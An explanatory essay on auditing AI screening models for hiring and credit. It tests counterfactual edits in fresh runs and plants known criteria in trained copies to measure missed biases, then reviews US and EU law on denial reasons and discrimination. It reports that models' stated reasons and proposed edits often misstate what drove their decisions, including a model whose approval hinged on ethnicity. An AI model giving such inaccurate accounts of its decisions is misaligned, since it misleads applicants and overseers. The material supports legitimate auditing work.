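The auditor first records the model version, prompt, randomness setting, output format and any cut-off, and keeps them the same throughout the audit. Suppliers often let customers call a model by a general name that points to the newest version, so the model can change without notice. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of AI agents, warns that behaviour drifts between versions, and specifies a dated version in every call. On the last day of the audit, the auditor can also rerun a hundred of the original applications to check whether the decisions have changed.

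### From proposed edits to suspect criteria

The sample should include both accepted and rejected applications. The auditor asks what change would have led to an interview for each rejected applicant, and to a rejection for each accepted one. The answers for accepted applicants can reveal an unfair advantage, such as membership of a particular club.

The auditor asks the model for several edits to each application. Some requests let the model change anything, while others let it change only personal details and keep the jobs, dates and qualifications fixed.

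Suppose the model rejects Marta Reyes, the payroll analyst with two years of parental leave, in all five runs. It then proposes three edits, each tested in five fresh runs. The unrestricted edit replaces the leave with more payroll work and leads to five interviews. Of the two restricted edits, relabelling the leave as travel leads to four interviews, and deleting a women's accounting network leads to none. The extra work may have succeeded only because the employer wants recent experience, but the result of relabelling the leave suggests the model may be counting parental leave against her. The network might still matter for an applicant closer to the cut-off, even though deleting it didn't change the decision for Reyes.

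Because rerunning an unchanged application can also flip the decision, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, propose asking how an edit changes the probability of an outcome:

$$\text{effect of an edit} = P(\text{interview} \mid \text{edited}) - P(\text{interview} \mid \text{original})$$

With five runs of each version, an auditor might count an edit as confirmed if the model rejects the original applicant at least four times and chooses to interview the edited one at least four times. Suppose the model would interview an applicant half the time and the edit makes no difference. The chance of at least four rejections in five runs is 6/32, as is the chance of at least four interviews, so the edit would pass with a probability of (6/32)², or about 3.5%, compared with 25% for a single run of each version. Even with five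 runs, about 21 of 600 useless edits to such borderline applications would pass.

Adding or changing text can also affect a decision, whatever the text means. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this on factual questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers with short profiles. The models chose one and explained why they had ruled out another, often citing a fact missing from its profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact or, in a separate run, an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

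With four options, adding the missing fact led three small open models to choose the edited option more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the original three when they had six options. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence had a greater effect when Rastogi added it to the option the model had criticised than to one the model had not mentioned. For Reyes, a suitable control would be to reword the line about parental leave without changing its meaning. If the reworded line also led to an interview, the auditor could not attribute the changed decision to the leave.

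The software that extracts the model's answers also needs checking. One of Rastogi's extraction rules was wrong in 17.1% of the responses that could be used to test it, returning the option the model had just rejected. Left uncorrected, this error would have led the study to report six significant results instead of four.

If the screening model writes out the whole edited résumé, it may favour its own style when it judges the result. For this reason, Yashwant and colleagues recommend using models from different families to write and score test résumés. In a combined audit, the screening model can instead list the exact replacements, and ordinary software can make them.

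The auditor then groups the confirmed edits by criterion, such as parental leave or neighbourhood, and counts the applicants affected, because counting edits would give too much weight to an applicant with three versions of the same change. An edit that changes two things stays in its own group until further edits test each change separately.

Finally, the auditor tests each suspect criterion on applications not used in the search. For parental leave, each new application would appear once with a gap for leave and once with an equally long gap for travel, and the auditor would count the discordant pairs. The auditor needs new applications because a search through thousands of edits will turn up some patterns by chance. Blandfort and Pawar ran into this problem. In the data they used to choose their settings, models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour seemed to come mainly from two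 sets of tests, but that pattern disappeared in the data they had held back.

Testing more criteria raises the smallest bias the auditor can reliably detect. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated detection limits for the case where a fifth of pairs are discordant. With 800 pairs and a correction for five criteria, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.4 percentage points. With a correction for fifty criteria, the gap would have to be 6.5 points for the same chance of detection. A shorter list improves sensitivity only a little, but it greatly reduces the number of model calls.

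### What the extra calls buy

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 applications, requests three edits for each in separate calls, and runs every original and edited application five times:

$$\underbrace{1{,}000 \times 5}_{\text{original decisions}} + \underbrace{1{,}000 \times 3}_{\text{requests for edits}} + \underbrace{1{,}000 \times 3 \times 5}_{\text{edited decisions}} = 23{,}000$$

Swapping one name for another on the same applications would take 1,000 × 2 × 5 = 10,000 calls. The 23,000 calls cover only the search for suspects. Testing on 1,000 new applications would take another 10,000 calls for each suspect, so an audit with five suspects would need 73,000 calls.

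The extra calls produce up to 3,000 proposals, each tailored to a particular application, and may reveal a criterion that nobody had planned to test. But the search can't find a criterion that the model never proposes, and it will often miss one that rarely decides the outcome by itself.

The search also does not measure how often a protected characteristic affects decisions, which a name swap measures directly. If the auditor reuses the original decisions, each additional swap takes 5,000 calls, so three swaps would take 20,000 in total, fewer than the search. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore test the obvious signals of race, sex, age and disability first.

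Most of the expense would be labour, because the calls are cheap. Arcuschin and colleagues paid about $3,512 for 2.3 million decisions on altered applications, at January 2026 prices and with bulk discounts for some models. At that average of 0.15 cents a decision, 23,000 calls would cost about $35. Reading 3,000 edits for a minute each would take 50 hours.

Repeating a run is useful only if the answers vary. With randomness switched off, Rastogi's models made their original choice again in all 1,264 checks. Vohra and Ravikiran also switched randomness off wherever they could, but two of the services they called still introduced random variation. A trial with a few dozen applications would show how many repeats the auditor needs.

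### Three sources of hypotheses

Because separate runs test every edit, the proposals could come from the screening model, another model or a search program. The screening model is the obvious choice if it has information about its own decisions that the others lack, but the evidence for that is weak. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, a model's predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at 0.24 across nine evaluations, while the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with that same behaviour at 0.35.

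The gap was smaller on DiscrimEval, a set of invented decisions on matters such as loans and promotions. A model's own predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.26, and other models' predictions at 0.29. The average measured behaviour of other models correlated at 0.31, so published audits of similar models are also a good source of factors to test. A model's own predictions still added a little information to that average, which is a reason to ask the screening model as well. But Blandfort and Pawar caution that this extra information might come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

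Asking a different model for edits is useful when the auditor can submit applications to a finished product but can't question the model inside it. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) gave a language model a text and the label a separate classifier had assigned to it, then asked for minimal changes that would produce another label. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five ways of writing such edits. Edits from language models read naturally but often failed to change the label. Methods that substituted words using the classifier's internal workings succeeded more often, but auditors seldom have access to those workings.

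A different model can also propose criteria instead of finished edits, as in Arcuschin and colleagues' search for influences that models leave out of their reasoning. The proposals for all three tasks cost $1.19 of the $5,043 total. But when the researchers repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, it found an effect of sex every time and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. An auditor should therefore run such a search more than once and add criteria suggested by people who know the job and its applicants.

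Systematic search doesn't rely on a model to suggest which details might matter. Mayne and colleagues tried every combination of two to four details, which took fewer than 2,000 calls per dataset. Ten details with ten possible values each would produce ten billion combinations. Tools such as DiCE and FACE search without trying every combination, but *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that they focus on showing people how to get a different outcome, not on auditing fairness.

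PreCoF, by Goethals, Martens and Calders, limits the search by changing one detail at a time. With 30 details and up to ten values for each, it would need at most 300 calls per applicant, excluding repeats. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, instead neutralises known proxies for protected characteristics and scores the application again. Reviewing 5% of decisions with this method found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers selected cases by group. But someone has to identify the proxies first, and correcting the flagged decisions did not bring selection rates to legal parity, because details labelled as merit also carried information about protected characteristics.

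Ordinary text has no fixed list of details, so a search program has to break it into pieces. The program in *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) hides a few words of a prompt, has a small language model fill the blank, and runs the new version. It keeps the versions whose answers come closest to contradicting the original answer and changes them further. It stops when it finds a clear contradiction or reaches its limit on model calls.

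On 500 prompts about moral questions, the search made Llama 3.1 8B contradict itself 75% to 85% of the time, depending on the randomness setting. When the researchers asked Llama to edit the prompts itself, with as few changes as possible, its edits led to contradictions only 12% to 15% of the time. The search had an advantage because it could try many versions and looked for the same kind of contradiction that the researchers then measured. The comparison also used open-ended answers, not yes-or-no decisions. Still, it suggests that searching can find edits that a model fails to propose.

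Many edits found by such a search would be odd wording changes unrelated to discrimination. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc suggest restricting the search to sensitive details and gendered pronouns when looking for bias. Their program mostly replaces words with underscores, which signal to the model that something is missing. If a résumé has a blank in place of the reason for a leave, the blank itself might count against the applicant, so an auditor should also try replacing the reason with ordinary words.

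None of these studies compared all three sources on screening decisions. An auditor could compare them by giving each source the same number of calls and counting how many of its suspects are confirmed when tested on new applications. Until someone does this, it is safest to combine the proposals and record the source of each.

### Planting a known criterion

If a model's edits reveal nothing suspicious, the auditor needs to know how often a self-audit misses a criterion that affects decisions. Kalyvas and colleagues recommend testing the reliability of self-generated counterfactuals instead of assuming it, but a high flip rate does not measure how often criteria are missed. An experimenter could test for misses by planting a criterion in the model and checking whether it appears in the edits.

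The experimenter would first list 20 criteria, such as parental leave, a particular district and a particular sport. They would then train 40 copies of a screening model, each on decisions that follow one criterion chosen at random, sometimes as a penalty and sometimes as an advantage. The prompt must not state the criterion, because otherwise the model could just repeat it. The experimenter would use matched pairs to confirm that each copy uses its planted criterion and that the other 19 have no effect. Someone who doesn't know which criterion each copy received would then run the self-audit.

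Suppose the self-audit reports the planted criterion in 24 of the 40 copies, a detection rate of 60%. The copies also provide 40 × 19 = 760 opportunities to report an innocent criterion, and the self-audit does so 38 times, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Despite the low false-alarm rate, most of its reports are wrong:

$$\frac{24}{24+38} \approx 39\%$$

The combined audit would test all 62 reports on new applications. If that test confirms 80% of the correct reports and 5% of the false ones, about 19 correct reports and two false ones would remain, so about 90% of the remaining reports would be correct. The test can't recover the 16 planted criteria that the self-audit missed.

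To control for guesswork, the experimenter would also ask the same questions of the original model, which has not had the extra training. Plunkett and colleagues did this with their planted preferences. If the original model's edits mentioned parental leave as often as those of the copies trained to penalise it, the copies' edits would not be evidence of any knowledge of the planted penalty.

The experiment should also vary the strength of the criterion, because a self-audit might detect a penalty that reverses half of all decisions but miss one that reverses 2%. Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar limit for name swaps when they planted disparities. A planted criterion may also be easier to report than one a model acquired by accident, because the training might teach the model to describe the new behaviour as well as follow it. A high detection rate would therefore be less informative than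 a low one.

### Comparing the three audits

The call counts in the table assume 1,000 applications and five runs of every decision.

| | Self-audit | Correspondence audit | Combined audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must know beforehand | Which criteria would be suspect | Which characteristic or proxy to test, and how to signal it | Which criteria would be suspect, and a fair comparison for each |
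| Access needed | Questioning the model and rerunning it | Submitting applications and seeing decisions | Both, with the model version fixed |
| Main causes of false alarms | Chance flips and edits that change several things | Poor matching, random variation and many tests | The same as in a correspondence audit, but with fewer criteria to test |
| What it misses | Criteria the model does not propose | Criteria the auditor does not test | Criteria nobody proposes, and effects too small for the second sample |
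| Calls | 11,000 with one edit per application | 10,000 for one swap | 23,000 with three edits per application, plus 10,000 per suspect |

An outside auditor will often have only the access needed for a correspondence audit, but can still use fresh runs to test edits from another source. Fresh runs also have an advantage over self-calling, in which the model queries a copy of itself, because the auditor controls exactly what each run receives.

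### Who runs the audit

The employer has the prompt and the real applications, and the software supplier can hold the model version constant, but both benefit if the audit finds no problems. Many of an auditor's choices could affect the outcome, including which applications to sample, what counts as a confirmed edit, and whether to compare parental leave with travel or with uninterrupted work. An auditor with a stake in the result could choose favourable options without falsifying any data.

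Reporting thresholds are another such choice. Yashwant and colleagues propose reporting each result against a strict threshold for researchers and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers, with both clearly labelled. A company that publishes only the relaxed results could pass an audit it would fail under the strict threshold. Strict thresholds also have problems. In the researchers' example, one borderline warning concerned the neutral baseline, to which they had added no demographic signal.

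An independent auditor should choose the sample and thresholds and write them down before seeing any results. Blandfort and Pawar fixed their main claims before opening their held-back data, and reported the three outcomes that did not hold up. In a combined audit, the auditor should likewise publish every suspect tested, including those that the second sample cleared. The employer and supplier should not see that sample in advance, because they could adjust the prompt to pass the test.

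To be independent, the auditor also needs to get the model's decisions directly. If the supplier runs the model and passes on only the model's proposed edits, the auditor can't check whether those edits change the decisions or what the supplier left out. Companies can make a model's explanations look fairer than its decisions. If applicants' records are confidential, the auditor could work inside the employer's systems and take away only the counts.

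## Whether an edit can serve as the reasons owed to a rejected applicant

A rejected applicant wants to know the reasons for one decision, not the patterns across many applications that an auditor looks for. A lender could turn a decision-flipping edit into a one-sentence explanation, such as "We would have approved your loan if you had earned $6,000 more." Lenders in the United States have to give reasons when they deny credit, and people in the European Union can ask for an explanation of many automated decisions. A tested edit can contribute to the European explanation, but it is a poor substitute for the American reasons, because the smallest change that would reverse a denial may have little to do with why the lender denied the loan.

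### What a US lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination and also entitles rejected borrowers to "a statement of reasons" (U.S. Code, 2021). The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with an official commentary in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.

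The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons for the denial. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, though. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

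An edit gives the applicant more information than Regulation B requires, because it includes the direction and size of a change. But it can still violate the regulation if it identifies the wrong factor.

An edit can also describe the wrong stage of the process. If a language model passes an application and a loan officer then denies it, the lender's reasons must come from the officer's review. The model's edit would explain the screening step, which the applicant passed.

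Under the deadlines, a lender that waits for the applicant to ask for reasons might not write them until four months after the application arrived. If it requests the edit only then, the edit may come from a newer version of the model than the one that made the decision.

### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own software was no defence. In a footnote, it added that lenders could use explanations produced after the fact, which include self-generated counterfactuals, only if they could validate the explanations' accuracy. The CFPB thought this might be impossible for some models.

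Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender that picks reasons from a standard checklist can't just tick the closest one if it is not the real reason. In the CFPB's example, an algorithm denies a loan because of the applicant's profession. The lender would probably break the law by citing "insufficient projected income", even if it believed that the profession mattered because of its effect on future income. A language model could easily make the same substitution in its edit, by raising the applicant's income when the job title had decided the outcome.

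The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It argued that guidance should reduce the burden on companies and announced that it was cutting back enforcement to what the law strictly requires. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons. The circulars had only interpreted the act and Regulation B, and the CFPB had said in the 2023 circular that such documents imposed no legal requirements on lenders. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice does not dispute the analysis in any of the withdrawn documents. This is slightly overstated. The CFPB did write that many of the documents misread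 the law, but it did not criticise either circular. Its main example was an opinion about the fees that large banks charge for answering customers' requests.

A new CFPB rule amending Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, none of which concerns the notices. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, as it stood in August 2026, still required accurate principal reasons. A lender that sends untested edits can therefore still violate the regulation, although the CFPB is less likely to pursue it. State attorneys general and banking regulators can also enforce federal consumer finance law.

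### The smallest change and the principal reason

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 70 on this invented formula:

$$\text{score} = 40 - 10 \times \text{missed payments} + 3 \times \text{years in job} + \frac{\text{income in thousands of dollars}}{2}$$

An applicant has missed three payments, has spent six years in the same job and earns $78,000. The score is 40 − 30 + 18 + 39 = 67, so the lender denies the loan.

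The commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The first method uses the average for people who only just passed, and the second uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The table uses the first method.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
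|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments (40 minus 10 for each) | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Years in job | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| Income | 39 | 29 | +10 |

The principal reason is the missed payments, the only factor on which this applicant did worse than people who just passed.

Three different edits would reverse the denial. The applicant could have spent one more year in the job, earned $6,000 more or missed one payment fewer. To compare them with Gower's distance, which depends on each factor's range, let missed payments run from 0 to 4, years in the job from 0 to 25 and income from 0 to $100,000:

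$$\text{one more year: } \frac{1/25}{3} \approx 0.013 \qquad \text{\$6,000 more: } \frac{6/100}{3} = 0.020 \qquad \text{one payment fewer: } \frac{1/4}{3} \approx 0.083$$

The smallest edit that changes the decision is one more year in the job. This edit is truthful, but it concerns a factor on which the applicant was already stronger than many people who got a loan. A notice that gave only "length of employment" would violate the commentary by leaving out the principal reason.

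The omission could harm the applicant. If the lender's records had wrongly attributed two of the three missed payments to this applicant, the correct score would be 87, well above the pass mark. An applicant who read "missed payments" in the notice could spot the mistake and have it corrected, while one who read "one more year in your job" might wait a year for a loan they should have had at once. Congress had such mistakes in mind. The CFPB's 2022 circular quotes a 1970s Senate report which says that reasons help applicants put things right when a lender has acted on misinformation.

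Asking the model only for changes the applicant could make would make the problem worse. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so the model's answer would leave it out even when it was the principal reason for the rejection.

Sometimes the edit and the reason are the same. If a lender automatically denies anyone with a past bankruptcy, it must disclose the bankruptcy as a reason for the denial. For an applicant who meets every other requirement, deleting the bankruptcy is also the only edit that reverses the denial.

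### Job and university applicants in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies only to creditors, so it doesn't give someone rejected for a job or a university place a right to reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more than creditors. As the CFPB explained in the 2023 circular, anyone who rejects a person even partly because of information in a consumer report, such as a credit report, must send a notice. This includes employers and landlords.

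When a credit score contributed to the decision, the notice must also list the key factors that lowered the score, in order of their effect on it. That order can differ from a ranking by size of edit. In the loan example, missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 30 points, but the edit to them is the largest of the three.

If an employer runs its own language model on a résumé and uses no outside report, neither statute gives the applicant a right to reasons. Marta Reyes, the payroll analyst rejected after two years of parental leave, would get reasons only if the employer volunteered them. The same is true of a student whose application essay gets a low mark from a university's model.

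An employer that buys scores from an outside company may have more duties if the scores count as consumer reports. The CFPB issued a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and promotion in 2024 but withdrew it in May 2025.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In European law, the right also applies outside lending. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An introductory passage of the regulation refers to a right to obtain an explanation of such a decision and to challenge it, and gives as examples automatic refusals of online credit and recruitment without human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice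 quoted this passage in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (CJEU, 2023).

These rules can apply even when someone else makes the final decision. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen*, the court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender that refused the loan relied heavily on it. The same reasoning might cover a hiring tool whose verdict recruiters nearly always follow, although the case concerned only credit.

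The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the explanation must contain in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer's score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal was hard to understand. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information, and a second court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet would have to provide.

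According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. That information is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 partly as a way to explain decisions under the GDPR.

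How much the remark permits is less clear. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) takes it to mean that such information might be sufficient in a credit case. The press release is worded more cautiously, and the Court of Justice leaves the decision in each dispute to the national court. A single smallest edit would be a weak explanation under either reading. In the loan example, it would not show the applicant how the lender had used the missed payments or the income. A description of how changes in each of the three factors would have affected the result comes much closer to what the court asked for.

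The court also ruled that handing over the algorithm does not count as an explanation, because the customer could not be expected to understand it. For a language model, the equivalent would be handing over billions of numbers. A screening company could describe its prompt, the data it supplied and the cut-off it used, but it may not know what principles the model applied. Tested edits can partly fill this gap by showing how the model responded to particular changes.

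A company can't refuse every request by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. EU law also overrides any national rule that generally denies access when a trade secret is involved.

### When the stated edit would not have worked

In tests published in 2025, most of the edits that models proposed as the smallest change failed to reverse the decision in a fresh run. Suppose the lender's model gives six more months in the job as enough for approval, but the score with that edit would have been 68.5, which is still too low. If the lender passes this explanation on, the applicant may turn down a better job, wait six months, apply again and be denied again.

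The false statement has different legal consequences in the two systems. Under Regulation B, the lender only needs to name the factor, so a notice that said "length of employment" would not have included the false figure, but it would have wrongly left out the missed payments. In the EU, a company that uses an edit to show how different data would have changed the result is making a claim about the outcome itself, and here that claim is false. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the judgment as requiring the principles "actually applied". A court that requires this is unlikely to accept a model's mistaken prediction of its own behaviour.

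An edit can pass a fresh run and still be an inadequate reason, as the extra year in the job shows. A failed edit may still name the right factor. For example, if the model had proposed too small a change in missed payments, the lender could still have taken the correct principal reason from it.

The lender could avoid false promises by testing each edit in several fresh runs before disclosing it and discarding any that did not reliably lead to approval. If the unedited application was also sometimes approved, an honest lender would have to tell the applicant that chance played a part. Testing three edits 20 times each would cost about nine cents at the average price Arcuschin and colleagues paid.

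Finding the principal reasons takes a different test. The lender could adapt the commentary's first method. It would replace one factor at a time with the typical value for applicants who narrowly passed, and measure how much the model's approval rate rises. In the loan example, reducing the missed payments from three to one raises the score to 87 and reverses the denial, while replacing the years in the job or the income with typical values lowers the score. The test identifies the missed payments without relying on the model to name them. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept this test for a language model, because the commentary's methods assume that every factor has its own score.

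Neither test would catch an influence that nobody thought to vary. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved a janitor's loan only when the application described him as African American. A rejection notice citing his income would have matched the model's reasoning but left out his ethnicity.

Omitting edits that mention a protected characteristic, as a lender might be tempted to do, would make the notice inaccurate if that characteristic was a principal reason for the rejection. The lender would also face any liability for the discrimination itself. A notice that mentions age does not necessarily reveal a violation, because the act permits lenders to consider age in certain credit scoring systems.

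### Whether companies should send counterfactual notices

The best argument for including an edit is that the usual reasons are uninformative. An applicant who reads "income" on a denial notice can't tell whether another $500 or another $50,000 would have been enough. An edit gives the applicant a figure to use in planning or objecting. If the lender states that an income of $84,000 would have led to approval, an applicant whose payslips show $85,000 can easily see the mistake.

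An edit also commits the company to a claim that others can test. A regulator could run the edited application and see whether the decision changes, but could not test a one-word reason such as "income" this way. Because an edit describes only one result, a company can disclose it without publishing its scoring rules. This advantage is smaller in the EU, where companies may have to disclose trade secrets to a court anyway.

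The argument against giving applicants an edit as the reason is that a precise figure can mislead them more than a vague reason would. Applicants will take "one more year in your job" as both the explanation for the denial and a promise about next time, and it may be neither. Real changes also come in groups, so a person who stays another year may also get a pay rise or miss another payment. By then the lender may have replaced the model or raised its pass mark.

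Companies could keep most of the benefit by choosing the reasons before the edits. The lender would identify the principal reasons with its own tests, then look for the smallest change to each of those factors that would reverse the decision. In the loan example, the notice would give missed payments as the reason and add that the lender would have approved the same application with two missed payments instead of three. If no single change to a principal factor were enough, the lender could report a combination of changes, as long as each was necessary. It would also need to give the decision date and say that the result describes that application under the rules then in use, because a different model might assess a later application.

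## How discrimination law would treat the results of a self-audit

An accurate explanation of a rejection does not show that it was lawful. To win a discrimination case in the United States, an applicant generally has to prove disparate treatment or disparate impact. If changing only the applicant's race reverses the decision in repeated fresh runs, that is strong evidence that race affected the decision. But disparate treatment also involves intent, and it is unclear whose intent matters when a model decides. Disparate impact depends on how often each group passes the screen, which individual edits cannot show.

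### Changing one thing at a time

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court explained how to test whether one of these traits was a but-for cause of a decision, meaning that the decision would have been different without it: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An auditor can run almost exactly this test on a model by changing only the signal of an applicant's race and rerunning it, whereas a court can only infer what a human manager would have decided.

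The legal standard also determines what happens to applicants when a penalty lowered their score but didn't change the outcome. In the earlier scoring example, an employer subtracted four points from everyone in group B. Suppose the groups are races. Race was a but-for cause of rejection for a group B graduate with 5.6 years of experience, who would have been accepted as a member of group A, but a group B graduate with 5.2 years would have been rejected either way.

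The second graduate may still have a claim. Since 1991, Title VII has required only that race was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also contributed. If the employer proves that it would have rejected the applicant anyway, the court can declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop and award legal fees, but it can't award damages or make the employer hire the applicant.

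Age claims are harder to win because the Supreme Court held in Gross v. FBL Financial Services (2009) that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, requires but-for cause. If group B consisted of older applicants, the graduate with 5.2 years would lose a disparate treatment claim. An auditor should therefore report how much an edit changes the probability of an interview as well as whether it flips the decision. A drop from 40% to 30% could help show a motivating factor even if the model usually rejects both versions.

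White and male applicants can also use the results of a self-audit as evidence. Many of the hiring models that researchers audited in 2025 and 2026 favoured Black or female candidates. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that people from majority groups don't need extra proof to bring a Title VII claim.

### Whether a model's reason can stand for the employer's

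A model has no intent that the law recognises, and the employer may not know what the model responds to. A federal judge raised this problem in Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit over hiring software. The judge asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a supplier that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge reasoned that nobody would be liable unless the supplier could be, but the supplier of a language model may not know what the model responds to either.

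An applicant could argue that the model in effect applies an explicit racial rule. Courts treat such rules as disparate treatment even when the employer means no harm. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the employer required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average, and the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. But that employer had knowingly adopted its rule, and a court might not extend the principle to a pattern that nobody chose or noticed in a model's decisions.

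An employer would weaken its legal position if it learned from a self-audit that changing an applicant's race reliably reverses the model's decisions and kept using the model. It could no longer say that it was unaware of the unequal treatment.

The model's explanation is much weaker evidence than the fresh runs. If a recruiter says that the company wanted someone younger, a court can usually treat this as the employer's statement, because the recruiter was speaking as an employee about the job. A model is not an employee, and its stated reasons often omit what influenced it. If the model proposes making an applicant ten years younger, that is a reason to test age, but the evidence comes from its decisions on applications that are otherwise identical.

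Those decisions can also undermine the employer's defence. In many cases without direct evidence of bias, courts follow a procedure from McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973). The applicant makes a basic case, the employer gives a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant tries to show that this reason is a pretext. Suppose an employer says it rejected Marta Reyes, the payroll analyst with two years of parental leave, for a lack of recent experience. If relabelling the leave as travel leads to an interview in every fresh run, the lack of recent experience can't fully explain the rejection. Reyes would still have to connect the treatment of parental leave to sex, by showing either that the employer used leave as a stand-in for sex or that this treatment excluded more women than men.

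### Why disparate impact requires selection rates

According to the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), an applicant claiming disparate impact must prove a significant disparity that harms a protected group, a specific practice or criterion, and a causal link between the two.

Suppose the payroll employer's model screens 400 women and 600 men and selects 80 of the women and 180 of the men for interviews. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, and the ratio between them is:

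$$\frac{80/400}{180/600} = \frac{0.20}{0.30} \approx 0.67$$

This is below the 0.8 that serves as a warning sign under the four-fifths rule. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap, and often look for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations. Over both groups, the model selected 26% of applicants, so:

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.20}{\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.74 \times \left(\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{600}\right)}} \approx 3.5$$

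Reyes's decision-flipping edit would add nothing to either calculation. A list of 30 women whose rejections flip when the auditor relabels their parental leave would also add nothing, because it doesn't include the total number of women or the results for men.

Edits become useful once the auditor has established the disparity. Suppose the auditor relabels parental leave as travel in all 1,000 applications and reruns the model, which now selects 110 women and 185 men. The selection rates are 27.5% and 30.8%, and their ratio rises to 0.89. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3.3, so the model's treatment of parental leave accounts for about two-thirds of it. This result is evidence of a specific criterion and of a causal link between that criterion and the disparity.

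An applicant may not need to identify the criterion, though. Title VII allows a challenge to a whole decision process if its parts can't be separated for analysis, which is plausibly true of a language model. In the Workday case, the court accepted the use of the screening tools as the practice being challenged.

Even if an applicant proves the disparity, the employer can defend the criterion under Title VII by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that would exclude fewer people and that the employer refuses to adopt. A version of the model that treats parental leave like travel might be such an alternative if it selects equally good payroll analysts. The defence is easier in age cases, where the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

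### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact. Even before the order, the EEOC had not sued an employer over AI on its own initiative, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency had, however, filed a brief supporting the applicant in the Workday case.

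An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Title VII expressly prohibits disparate impact, and applicants can still sue.

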